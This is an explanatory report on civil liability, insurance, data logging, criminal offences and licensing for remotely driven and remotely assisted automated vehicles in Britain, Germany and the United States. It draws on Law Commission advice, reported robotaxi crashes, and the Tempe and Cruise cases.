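The Commission concluded in 2023 that the insurer should pay first. It wanted to require two kinds of licensed company to have insurance. One is the no-user-in-charge operator (NUICO), which is responsible for vehicles that drive themselves with no responsible person on board. The other is the entity for remote driving operation (ERDO), which would run remote driving outside that scheme. A NUICO would need a single policy covering self-driving, remote driving and failed handovers. The insurer would be liable for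 any damage the vehicle caused unless a person in the vehicle, or within line of sight of it, was driving. The victim would therefore not have to find out whether software or a remote operator had been in control.

The Commission was more cautious about who should pay in the end. The insurer could recover from anyone else who was liable, and the Commission expected most such claims to be against other road users or the producers of hardware and software. It did not think the insurer should sue the NUICO or ERDO, because that would mean suing its own customer, and raising the customer's premium would be cheaper. According to the Law Commission's analysis of responses, however, insurers supported the scheme on condition that they could recover from the remote driving company if it was at fault, and that the company had to record and disclose data.

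The policy would also have to pay when a hacker or terrorist took over a vehicle. Otherwise the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers with money from motor insurers generally, might have to pay. The Bureau objected to "potentially unbounded strict liability" for uninsured remotely driven vehicles. The Commission agreed that ordinary motorists should not pay for a remote driving company's poor security.

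### What section 2 of the 2018 Act covers

Section 2 is in the part of the Act headed *Automated vehicles*, which has been in force since April 2021. It makes the insurer liable if three conditions are met:

- an automated vehicle caused an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain;
- the vehicle had insurance at the time;
- the insured person or anyone else suffered damage as a result.

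Some public bodies are allowed to run vehicles without insurance, in which case the owner pays instead of an insurer. Compensation covers death, injury and damage to property, but not damage to the vehicle itself, goods it was carrying for payment, or property in the insured person's care. Injury claims have no upper limit, while the limit for property was £1.2 million when the Commission reported. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame but, with narrow exceptions, cannot rely on the policy's terms to avoid paying. Liability also applies if the vehicle only partly caused the accident.

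The victim still has to prove causation and damage, and causation may not always be simple. If somebody steps out too late for any driver to stop and the vehicle hits them, an insurer might argue that the vehicle did not cause the accident. The Act does not define "cause" any further.

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a vehicle counts as automated only if it is on a list kept by the Secretary of State, and it is driving itself only when no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A vehicle receiving remote assistance can meet this test, because the assistant only advises and the vehicle does not depend on anyone watching. A vehicle that is remotely driven, or that needs a remote supervisor to watch it, can't.

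A replacement definition that Parliament passed in 2024 treats a vehicle as driving itself whenever an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, which removes the question about monitoring. A remote driver who takes over would presumably disengage the feature, so the new definition probably still excludes remote driving. However, the published text of section 2 had not changed by July 2026.

The government had not adopted the Commission's wider scheme either. In December 2025 the UK government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, stated that an insurance policy "may also need to cover any remote human intervention". According to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the government plans to consult further and then make secondary legislation by the second half of 2027. Until then, someone injured by a remotely driven car in Britain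 has to rely mainly on negligence.

### If the car in Austin had hit a child

Suppose a child had been crossing to the school bus in Austin when the Waymo set off, and the car had hit the child. The child's care and lost future earnings come to 1 million in local currency. As in the real case, a remote agent had just given the car a wrong answer about the bus's signals. Suppose also that the agent was careless.

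In Texas, nobody has to compensate the child until there is a settlement or judgment. A parent sues on the child's behalf, probably naming the agent, the agent's employer and Waymo, and must prove that at least one of them was negligent. The family generally can't sue the defendants' liability insurers directly, so in the meantime it depends on its own health insurance, if it has any. If the family proves that the agent was negligent, the employer owes the damages and its insurer pays up to the policy limit. The jury divides responsibility by percentage, and a defendant with 50 per cent or less usually pays only its own share, so the child may not receive full compensation if one of the responsible companies has no money.

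An American court might not consider the agent's conduct at all. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Yoshida interviewed Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin who studies these statutes. Gallun said that where state law names the automated driving system as the operator, as in Texas, claims about products and company conduct replace traditional driver liability. That may be too strong for this example, because people who are not driving can also owe a duty of care. But the family would be arguing without the reasonable-driver standard, which courts have long experience applying. Courts have little or no experience of what a reasonable remote assistant does with a few seconds and a camera picture.

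The family would have a much simpler claim if the same crash happened in Britain and the car was on the list. The vehicle was driving itself, since the agent only advised it, and it at least partly caused the accident. The insurer would therefore pay the £1 million without the family having to prove that the agent was careless. The insurer could argue that the child was partly to blame, but it would have to prove this, and English courts seldom blame young children. If the robotaxi company holds the policy, employs the agent and made the software, the insurer may have nobody else worth suing. It would then bear the loss, and the company would pay through higher premiums.

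In Germany, the family can claim against the keeper and directly against the keeper's motor insurer. The family must prove that the injury arose from the vehicle's operation. A wrong answer from a control centre is clearly not force majeure, and a child under ten is not responsible for accidentally causing a collision with a motor vehicle. Strict liability is capped at €5 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, or €10 million if an autonomous driving function was in use, so the €1 million is well within either limit. The keeper's compulsory policy must also cover the technical supervisor. As in Britain, the insurer pays first and may then pursue a manufacturer.

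The results change if the agent was driving the car remotely. In Germany the keeper remains strictly liable, because section 7 applies to the operation of the vehicle whoever is driving. In Britain the child falls outside section 2 and has to prove negligence. In the United States the claim may become easier, because the family can compare the operator with an ordinary careful driver. Alabama's statute expressly makes anyone who drives a commercial vehicle remotely its operator. Gallun said that ordinary negligence could then apply directly to that person, and that the company could still be vicariously liable.

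### Changing the cause

Other things can go wrong when the agent only gives advice. The image may be stale, so that the agent answers correctly for the picture on the screen, but the bus has since put out its stop arms. The agent may notice a mistake and send a correction that never arrives because the connection is lost. Or the car may detect the child but drive on because its software treats the agent's answer as final.

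In Britain and Germany, the family's task is the same in all of these cases, and the cause matters only when the insurer considers whether it can recover what it paid. In Texas, the family's whole case depends on the cause.

| What went wrong | What the child must prove in Texas | Whom a British or German insurer might pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answer | A reasonable agent would have answered differently, and the answer caused the crash | An outside firm that employs the agent, if the policy does not protect it |
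| Stale image | The company should have warned the agent of the delay or discarded the late answer, or the display system was defective | The maker of the video or display system |
| Lost connection | The company should have prepared for a lost signal, or the network provider was at fault | The network provider in theory, though proof would be difficult |
| The system should have refused the advice | The software was defective, and a safer design was feasible | The developer of the automated driving system |

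The stale image case is probably the worst for the Texas family. The agent did nothing wrong, so the employer is not liable for an employee's negligence. The family would have to challenge the design of the whole operation, which takes documents and experts it does not have at the start. Koopman told Yoshida that proving an automated vehicle defective means reverse engineering its software, and that product liability claims are too expensive and unlikely to succeed for individual victims.

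A lost connection may be less of an obstacle to compensation than the consultation responses suggest. The industry knows that mobile signals drop, so a company whose cars depend on one will struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. A Texas family might do better to claim against that company than against the network provider, on the grounds that the car should have waited.

The number of defendants also depends on how the business is organised. Waymo both develops the automated driving system and runs the service, so one company fills several of the roles that could otherwise blame one another. A fleet that combines one firm's car, another's software and a third's call centre is much closer to the Commission's worst case, and insurer-first payment would help the victims of such a fleet most.

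### Crashes with a remote operator

Remote operators were already driving in some publicly reported crashes. Electrek (2026) describes three involving Tesla robotaxis. In one, in July 2025, a car would not move forward and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In another, in January 2026, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator who took over hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Both speeds were within the 10 mph limit Tesla has described for its remote operators.

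Electrek reports that the fence crash caused an injury that did not require a hospital visit. Because a remote operator was driving at the time, the crash is more useful than the barricade crash for thinking about compensation. The operator's choices were also simple enough for an ordinary negligence claim, since a court could examine why a driver accelerated over a kerb without anyone reverse engineering the software.

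The third crash was in Houston. In its report to the federal regulator, Tesla entered the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which it had not done in any of its other 21 reports on crashes involving its automated driving system. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, identifies a report numbered 13781-15395 as a remote operator collision involving a Model Y. Such an entry would help a victim considerably because it is the company's own statement that a person was driving, which is often the fact in dispute.

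The total may be higher by now. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter analysis of federal crash data from November, Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators. An intervention before a crash did not necessarily cause it.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote staff at companies other than Tesla typically advise the software instead of driving. Their mistakes are therefore harder to see in a crash report, which is partly why Tesla features so heavily here. The clearest example of such a mistake is the wrong command that sent a Waymo through a red light in January 2024.

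None of these crashes did enough harm to make a long lawsuit worthwhile. A company can pay for a fence and a minor injury privately, so public records don't reliably show how many people have been compensated. Larger claims may not produce a ruling either. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla quietly settled a case over a fatal crash in 2023. That case concerned software supervised by a person in the car, not a remote operator, but it illustrates how a company can compensate one family while leaving the legal questions unanswered for the next.

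### Logs and recordings

A bystander would see much the same thing in each version of the Austin crash: a car that has stopped for a school bus sets off and hits a child. Only records can show whether the agent was careless or saw an outdated image. They would have to include the question the car sent, the picture as it appeared on the agent's screen, the time at both the car and the agent's workstation, the agent's answer, and what the software did with it. Footage from the car's cameras would not be enough, because they may have recorded the stop arms clearly while the agent was looking at an older frame.

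The company usually holds all of these records. Tesla kept its crash narratives confidential until May 2026, so the public did not learn how the July 2025 crash happened until about ten months after it. In the United States, a victim can demand such records through the court, but usually only after deciding whom to blame and suing them.

Ordinary crash recorders store too little data to explain many crashes. The American standard that the Law Commission described in 2023 required data from the 5 seconds before a crash, but in around a third of crashes the driver had begun braking earlier. The American regulator concluded from a year of recordings in 100 cars that investigators would need 20 seconds of data to understand 90 per cent of crashes. The insurer Allianz estimated that 5 seconds of data would be enough to resolve only 42 per cent of accidents with injuries. An expert group advised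 recording from 30 seconds before a collision to 10 seconds after it.

Even a record of the 30 seconds before a crash may be too short for remote assistance, because an agent might approve a route a minute before the car reaches the dangerous part of it. A better rule would require a record of the whole exchange from the request for help onward, however long before the crash it began.

Current plans do not clearly require a record of a remote assistant's answer. The UK government expects international guidelines to require a time stamp when a vehicle starts or stops driving itself, when a person brakes, accelerates or steers while it is doing so, when it begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, and when it detects a collision. In a collision, the vehicle would also store sensor data and the system's own commands. The published list has no entry for a remote assistant's answer. Under those rules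 alone, the log of the Austin crash could show that the car was driving itself but not that somebody had told it to go.

German law is more specific and requires the keeper of a Level 4 vehicle to store data when the technical supervisor intervenes and when there is an accident or near miss. The data include commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside, as well as the connection's delay and available bandwidth. They would make it much easier to tell whether the supervisor gave a careless answer or saw an outdated image.

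The Commission recommended keeping basic data for at least 39 months. Victims in England normally have three years to bring an injury claim, and the extra three months would give companies time to find the data. The government is still weighing this period against the costs of storage and security. It has also accepted in principle that companies may need a legal duty to give data to insurers, though the 2024 legislation does not impose one directly.

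After a serious injury, the police investigation can take up much of the 39 months. *Call for Evidence*, the law firm DAC Beachcroft's response to the government, puts the typical investigation of a serious or fatal crash at 18 to 24 months and predicts that cases involving automated vehicles will take longer. The period is even less suitable for the child in our example, because in England and Wales the three years do not start until a child turns 18. A six-year-old could therefore sue at 20, more than a decade after the company had deleted the log. A rule that paused deletion whenever a child was hurt would solve this, and companies would have few extra logs to keep because such crashes should be rare.

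Some respondents did not want companies to hold the evidence. Allianz preferred that an independent body hold it, because drivers may fear that a manufacturer would hide data about a system failure. The personal injury lawyers wanted it to be a crime for a driver responsible for a collision to destroy the vehicle's data. An insurer that has already paid a claim has its own reason to demand the records and, unlike an injured pedestrian, can make access to them a condition of the policy.

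### Objections to making the insurer pay first

When the insurer pays the victim first, it takes over the unresolved dispute between the companies and must prove a defect or negligence to get its money back. If it cannot prove either, its customers pay for a faulty product through their premiums and the producer pays nothing. This is a weakness, especially where the law on software is unclear. But an insurer handles many claims, can afford experts, and can wait three years for an answer, whereas a family with an injured child cannot wait that long.

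A second worry is that companies will take less care if somebody else always pays. The Commission answered that a company with a bad record would face higher premiums, and that a regulator could fine it or suspend its licence. But premiums only encourage care if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones, and they may not be able to when remote driving is new and the operator holds the data. The full disclosure that insurers demand therefore matters for preventing accidents as well as for money.

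The size of the risk may be harder to deal with. A careless agent affects one car at a time, but a hacker who broke into a control centre might take over hundreds, and injury compensation has no limit. The Commission acknowledged that insurers might refuse to cover large fleets. It suggested copying Pool Re, a British scheme for terrorist damage to commercial buildings. The building's insurer pays the first part of a loss, a shared fund pays the next, and the government pays only if the fund runs out. The fund had not needed the government's money in 30 years, which is encouraging, but that record comes from attacks on buildings, and nobody knows how often someone will try to take over a fleet of cars.

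Cover can also lapse without the victim knowing. DAC Beachcroft warned that the 2018 Act will stop applying to a vehicle that loses its authorisation as self-driving, and that liability will then shift back from the insurer to the operator. It wants insurers to be notified when this happens, and a public register where anyone can check a vehicle's status. Victims could use the register to find out which law applied to their case, but those no longer covered by the Act would still have to prove fault to claim.

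The scheme also treats similar victims differently. A British child hit by a careless human driver has to prove fault, while a child hit by a self-driving car on the same street does not. Supporters can reply that witnesses can describe what a human driver did, while the evidence of what caused a robotaxi crash may exist only on a company's servers. That justifies helping the robotaxi's victim, but the other child still has to prove fault. German keeper liability avoids the problem because it applies to ordinary cars, remotely driven cars and robotaxis alike.

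## When remote staff or their employer commit an offence

An insurer can pay for an injured pedestrian's care, but it cannot take on a customer's criminal punishment, such as prison or the loss of a driving licence. The state brings criminal cases, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can prosecute even if nobody was hurt. Making the insurer pay first therefore does not settle whom to prosecute. In Britain, that still depends heavily on whether the remote worker was driving or advising.

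### What a driver risks and an assistant does not

The Law Commission has counted 81 offences that apply to driving, so drivers can commit many more crimes at work than most employees can. For some of these offences, the prosecution need not prove that the driver knew anything was wrong. All of them can apply to a remote driver, because they cover whoever is driving, wherever that person sits. A remote assistant is not a driver, so a prosecutor has to rely on general offences that Parliament did not write specifically for roads.

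An appendix to the Law Commission's advice compares what the two could face in England for similar carelessness:

| Result | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | Causing death by dangerous driving (up to life in prison) or by careless driving (up to five years) | Gross negligence manslaughter (up to life), but only for exceptionally bad conduct |
| Someone suffers a serious injury | Causing serious injury by dangerous or careless driving | No specific offence unless the assistant knowingly took an unreasonable risk |
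| Nobody is hurt | Dangerous or careless driving | Failing to take reasonable care for others' safety at work (up to two years) |

The workplace offence in the last row also covers cases of death and injury, but prosecutors seldom use it against individuals. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises taking action against the employer alone where the employer is mainly responsible. All the reported cases the Law Commission found involved a death. In one, a warehouse driver forgot to apply a handbrake, and the vehicle rolled back and killed a colleague. The court fined the driver £1,000 and the company £325,000, which was reduced to £275,000 on appeal.

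Gross negligence manslaughter is difficult to prove. The risk of death must have been serious and obvious at the time, and it is not enough that a further check would have revealed it. An assistant who failed to look at a second camera view would therefore probably not be guilty. The prosecution must also rule out other causes. After an explosion killed four people at a wood mill, the manslaughter case against its managing director failed because a machine fault unrelated to the director's negligence might have caused the explosion. An assistant could make the same argument whenever a software fault might have caused the crash.

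If the Austin school bus incident had happened in England, and the car had seriously injured a child after the agent carelessly answered "No", the agent would probably have faced only the workplace offence, if anything. But a remote driver who steered the car past the bus could have been charged with causing serious injury by careless driving.

There is a case for treating the assistant more leniently than the remote driver, because the assistant answers one question, often with little time and a limited view. But the difference in punishment is very large, given that the Law Commission calls the distinction between assisting and driving a matter of fact and degree. Someone who draws a path on a screen may not know whether the software treats it as advice or a command. The Law Commission proposed to make the law fairer to remote drivers and did not propose new offences for assistants.

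### A defence for faults beyond the driver's control

A remote driver may have little control over a dropped connection, a broken sensor or a badly designed workstation. The Law Commission therefore proposed a defence for remote drivers who work for a licensed company. They would not be guilty of a driving offence if a competent and careful driver in their circumstances:

- would not have been aware of the facts that made them liable; or
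- would not have avoided committing the offence.

English courts normally hold all drivers to the same standard, so a learner must drive as carefully as an experienced driver. Under the proposal, the court would instead compare the defendant with a careful remote driver who had the same poor signal and awkward workstation.

An earlier proposal would have given drivers immunity for problems with tyres, loads and seat belts that were beyond their knowledge and control. Respondents pointed out that sensors might alert a remote driver to such problems, and that the driver could then stop the car or ask a parent to fasten a child's belt. The Law Commission agreed that each case would depend on its facts. It also rejected a test based on what the driver actually knew, because drivers could then escape liability by not looking at their screens.

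The driver would have to produce enough evidence to raise the defence. The prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Courts already reach a similar result sometimes. In a case reported in 1986, a motorist's lights failed on a motorway, and the car hit an unlit vehicle as the motorist pulled onto the hard shoulder. A court quashed the conviction for careless driving because the magistrates had not taken enough account of the emergency. The Law Commission wanted a defence written into law so that remote drivers would not have to depend on a court's sympathy.

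### An unsafe load, bald tyres and a lost connection

The Law Commission tested its proposal on three imagined cases. In one, depot staff fail to secure a load properly, and the police stop the vehicle while a remote driver is driving it. Under current law the driver is guilty even if they had no way of knowing about the load. The proposed defence would protect the driver if nothing on the screen indicated a problem, but not if the screen showed a clear alert and the driver carried on when a careful driver would have stopped.

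In another case, colleagues skip the usual checks and a remote driver takes a car with bald tyres onto icy roads. The remote driver can't look at the tyres before setting off, as a driver at the vehicle normally would. The defence would succeed if a careful person in the same position would not have known about the tyres.

The third case involves a more serious charge, dangerous driving. A remote driver is following a left-hand bend when the connection drops. The car's emergency software takes it across the white line into the opposite lane. The connection returns, but another vehicle hits the car before the driver can move it back. The driver appears guilty because the car was on the wrong side of the road. The defence would succeed if a careful remote driver would not have avoided the collision.

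The verdict could be different if the screen had warned for a minute that the signal was failing and the driver had kept up speed. A jury might well decide that a careful driver would have slowed down before the bend. The connection log would therefore matter as much to the driver's defence as to an injured person's claim.

### When the employer answers

An employer "uses" a vehicle when its staff drive it on company business, and many traffic offences apply to anyone who uses a vehicle. The company would therefore be guilty over the unsafe load and the bald tyres even if its driver had a defence. A manager who knew about the load and did nothing could also be guilty of permitting the offence. The employee who failed to secure the load could face the workplace charge.

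It is harder to hold the company criminally responsible for the crash on the bend. Dangerous driving is an offence committed by the person driving, so if that person has a defence, there may be nobody to convict of it. The Law Commission wanted the regulator to investigate whenever the defence succeeded or led prosecutors to drop a case, and to penalise the company where appropriate. Prosecutors could also consider whether the company had broken health and safety law. The proposal would replace some criminal convictions of drivers with regulatory penalties for companies, and protect the public only if the regulator used its powers.

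Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* fifteen months after this advice, without the proposed defence. Under Part 2 of the Act, a "user-in-charge" is generally not liable for how a self-driving vehicle drives. A user-in-charge must be in the vehicle and able to take control, but not controlling it, so a remote driver does not qualify.

### Company offences under the 2024 Act

Under the Act, an authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the operator, or NUICO, is responsible for overseeing its driverless journeys. The same company may be both.

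When a self-driving car runs a red light, it commits a "traffic infraction" under the Act, but the company behind it does not commit a crime merely because of this. A traffic infraction is anything that would have been an offence or led to a penalty charge if a person had been in control. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) confirm that the self-driving entity may then face regulatory sanctions. The government may fine it, order it to prevent similar infractions, or order it to compensate road users for loss or annoyance.

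The self-driving entity avoids these sanctions if the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the sole cause of the infraction. If they are separate companies, they could dispute the cause when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. The entity would blame the operator's staff, and the operator would reply that the entity's software accepted the answer.

The main criminal offences for companies are giving the government false or misleading safety information and withholding information that the rules require. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Regulators rely on companies for much of what they know about a vehicle's safety, and the Department for Transport explains that existing laws on fraud, corporate manslaughter and workplace safety left gaps.

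Individuals can go to prison for up to five years for this offence. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Each company may have to name a manager responsible for the information. If the company gives false information or withholds information, that manager is also guilty unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions to prevent the offence. Other senior managers are guilty if they consented to or connived in the offence.

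The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes it an offence to use a vehicle, or cause or permit its use, while nobody is controlling it or in a position to do so. The offence does not apply to a vehicle that is driving itself with an authorised feature under a licensed operator's oversight. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five years if the vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone.

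The wording of this offence does not require the person in control to be inside the vehicle, so a remote driver with a working connection may satisfy it. If the connection drops and no authorised system takes over, nobody is in a position to control the car, and the company might be committing the offence. The company could argue that it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the connection would fail, but this would be as hard to maintain as in a claim for damages. The offence is not yet in force, so no court has considered the point.

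### Who receives the ticket for an empty car

The Miami Herald reports that a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno, California, in 2025, and that the officers had no driver to ticket.

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers that drafts laws for the states to adopt, had proposed a possible solution six years earlier. Under its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a company declares to the state that it is the "automated-driving provider" for particular vehicles. To qualify, it must have helped develop a driving system, submitted a safety assessment to the federal regulator, or registered with that regulator as a manufacturer. An owner cannot register an automated vehicle unless a provider has accepted responsibility for it. While the vehicle drives itself, the provider is its legal driver and, according to the drafters' comments,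 should receive any speeding ticket.

The provider also has a duty to take reasonable steps to follow the rules of the road. Designing a car that can cross a double yellow line to avoid an obstacle does not necessarily breach that duty, but the provider is responsible if the car commits a violation. This is true even if a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, because the system is still driving.

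The model act does not cover remote driving, although its comments recognise that a remote driver may take over from the automated system and so end the provider's role as driver. If someone takes over to avoid a crash that the system was about to cause, the Uniform Law Commission suggests that the law may treat the vehicle as still driving itself until the danger has passed, so that a remote driver is not blamed for the system's mistake.

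A model act has no force until a state adopts it, and no state appears to have adopted this one. The Washington State House of Representatives considered a bill that used the act's terms, but the bill did not become law.

California instead lets an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company, under rules that took effect on 1 July 2026. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it in the car with the registration papers or give it to a company representative at the scene. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed that the car's driving put people at risk of injury and marked the notice for priority review.

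The notice is not a ticket and carries no fine, as the car website Wheelfront points out. According to The Washington Times (2026), the department will investigate and decide what the company must fix. The department may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem or misses the deadline for forwarding a notice.

Critics say the lack of a fine favours companies over human drivers. But an ordinary traffic fine would cost a large robotaxi company almost nothing, whereas a restriction on its permit can cost it a good deal of business. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a California DMV announcement from April 2026, says the department can now limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. The notices give the department a record of individual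 violations, but they deter companies less if restrictions rarely follow.

### Tempe and the person in the driving seat

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the street. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driving seat to monitor the system. The NTSB, which investigated the crash, concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. Vasquez's lawyers said that Vasquez was only listening to a television programme playing on the phone.

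The NTSB also criticised Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking when Uber's system was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one and did too little to check that the remaining person was paying attention.

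An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was in the car, but a remote operator who must watch a vehicle and intervene immediately has much the same job. The case shows that prosecutors may charge the operator alone even when investigators also blame the employer. It is not a binding precedent because it ended in a plea and no appeal court ruled on how to divide responsibility between operator and employer.

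### Cruise and the incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to the federal regulator the next day but left out the dragging.

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with submitting a false report to influence an investigation. In November 2024, the company admitted this and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise kept to the terms. The federal regulator had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty.

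The criminal case was about what Cruise reported, not how its car drove, so it is a precedent for punishing a company's dishonesty. The British offence of giving false safety information targets similar conduct. Its 14-year maximum sentence would not apply to the San Francisco injury, because the injury happened before the false report. It could apply if the false report led a regulator to leave such cars on the road and one of them then dragged someone else.

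The fines were small for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. California did far more damage by suspending Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, though the suspension was probably not the only reason, since Cruise had other problems by then.

### Should the person at the desk take the blame?

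One objection to prosecuting remote staff is that low-paid employees may be convicted for failures that managers made likely, because staff are easy to identify and cannot afford the lawyers their employer can. The people who chose the software, the screens and the length of the shift are harder to connect to a particular crash. The Tempe crash supports this objection, since Uber's decisions had made it more dangerous for Vasquez to look away.

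The usual argument for prosecuting remote drivers is that people take less care when they have nothing to lose. This has some force, because a remote driver cannot be hurt in the crash. The Law Commission heard that remote drivers may have to fight a subconscious impression that they are playing a video game. The threat of prosecution could help to replace the instinct for self-preservation. But its effect is probably limited, since Vasquez was in the car and risked both injury and prosecution, and neither risk prevented the crash.

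The proposed defence would deal with part of the objection by protecting a driver from blame for a bad connection, but not for being drunk or ignoring an alert. Some respondents wanted to be sure that the defence would not lower safety standards. The Law Commission answered that the company would have to find another way to meet any duty its driver could not.

The defence would probably not have helped Vasquez, however. A careful driver would have been watching the road, so the court would have had no reason to excuse someone who was looking at a phone. The defence would also do little for a remote supervisor whose attention drifts after hours of watching a car that almost never needs help. The court would compare that supervisor with an imaginary person who stays alert, although real people find this very hard.

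The law can hold remote staff responsible for choices such as drinking or using a phone, while holding companies responsible for jobs that demand more attention than people can sustain. The Law Commission wanted companies to explain, before putting remotely driven vehicles on the road, how they would manage attention and rest periods. A prosecutor could then compare an operator's shift with what the company had promised, and any mismatch would be evidence against the company.

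Fear of prosecution can also discourage staff from reporting mistakes. The 2024 Act provides for separate safety investigations, which the Department for Transport says are meant to reduce future harm, not to establish blame. An operator may still hesitate to admit giving a wrong answer during a criminal investigation into the same crash.

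## Permits and licences in Britain, Germany, Japan and China

A permit lets a regulator examine the people, equipment and plans before a remote operation begins, and stop the operation later without proving a crime. Prosecutors can act on a remote operator's mistake only after it happens. Legislators can license either the individual driver, as they do for ordinary motorists, or the organisation that employs the remote staff.

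### The person or the company

An individual's licence depends on their age, eyesight, training and record. The state can take it away from someone who drinks or keeps breaking the rules, and the ban applies wherever that person works next. But individual licensing can do little about a company that buys a poor connection, gives its staff small screens or puts too few of them on duty, however well qualified they are.

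Licensing the organisation deals with these faults directly. The regulator can ask how the company will keep its operation safe, attach conditions, inspect the control centre and suspend the licence. Organisational licensing works less well against a careless individual. An operator dismissed by one company may start at another the following week unless somebody keeps a record. The regulator also depends heavily on what the company tells it.

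In the Austin school bus case, a test of the agent could have shown whether they knew the Texas rule on stop arms. Only an examination of the company could show how clear the picture was, how long agents had to answer, and how often they got such questions wrong.

A country can license both a company and the people who drive its vehicles. British hauliers already need an operator's licence to run heavy lorries, and each of their drivers needs a driving licence.

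### Britain's grey area

The Law Commission described remote driving in Britain as "neither prohibited nor expressly allowed". No law expressly requires the driver to be in the vehicle. However, the 1986 regulations on the construction and use of vehicles contain two relevant rules, neither written with remote driving in mind. Regulation 104 requires drivers to be in a position where they have proper control and a full view of the road ahead. Regulation 107 forbids leaving a vehicle on a road unattended by a licensed driver unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on.

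It is unclear how a court would apply regulations 104 and 107 to a remote driver. Trilvee told the Law Commission that it might breach regulation 104 whenever its car braked by itself after losing the signal, even if the connection returned within a few hundred milliseconds. Under regulation 107, a person attending a vehicle probably has to be near enough to have a reasonable chance of preventing interference with it. A remote driver may not meet that test, although a driver asleep in the cab has counted as attending a vehicle. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents the car industry, could think of no way for a remote driver to prevent interference except driving away.

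This uncertainty deters careful companies. Oxbotica said that a company planning a trial had to spend significant time and money dealing with lawyers and officials, and still could not be sure that the trial was legal. Insurers had refused to cover trials with no safety driver in the seat, partly because they feared for their reputation if a court later ruled the trials illegal.

The same legal uncertainty is much less likely to deter a company that never consults a lawyer. Britain had no licensing system for remote driving and no official check on connections, training or workstations. A clearly dangerous operation would break existing vehicle and workplace safety law, but many of the risks are not obvious from outside. The government's code of practice for trials was not legally binding.

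Both problems arise because no official is responsible for granting or refusing permission, so careful companies cannot get reliable approval and careless ones can go ahead without waiting for a decision.

### A ban with exceptions

The Law Commission wanted ministers to amend the 1986 regulations, a quick remedy that would not need a new Act of Parliament. The amendment would ban driving from beyond line of sight unless a safety driver was in the vehicle. The remote driver and the safety driver would both legally be driving, and both would have to be fit and qualified.

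A company that wanted to remove the safety driver would apply for a Vehicle Special Order, an exemption for particular vehicles or fleets. Britain had recently used such orders for trials of electric scooters. The company would submit a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that its operation is safe. Officials could then limit where the vehicles went, set rules for inspection and maintenance, and revoke the order if the company broke its conditions. The order would also exempt the vehicles from Regulation 107 and define "proper control" as control in the way the safety case described.

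The Law Commission considered a general order that would let anyone who met fixed criteria start operating without applying for a permit. It rejected the idea because too little was known to write the criteria. A system that is safe at low speed on simple roads may be dangerous elsewhere, so the Commission wanted officials to judge each use separately.

Developers also wanted to earn money from trials. StreetDrone, for example, pointed out that the existing general order stopped test vehicles from carrying goods, which made delivery services hard to test. Transport for London worried that unscrupulous companies would call a commercial service a trial to avoid stricter rules. The Law Commission accepted paid goods deliveries and paid delivery of the vehicle itself, but did not expect ministers to allow passenger services in the short term.

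This remedy would have given careful companies most of what they lacked, but it would have done little to restrain careless ones. The maximum fine was £1,000 for a car and £2,500 for a goods vehicle, with no penalty points or disqualification. The regulations also cover only roads, so a company could still have driven vehicles remotely across a town square.

### A licence for every remote driving company

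In the longer term, the Law Commission wanted every vehicle driven from beyond line of sight to be overseen by a company licensed as either a NUICO or an ERDO. The type of licence would depend on whether the company oversaw any vehicles with an authorised driverless feature.

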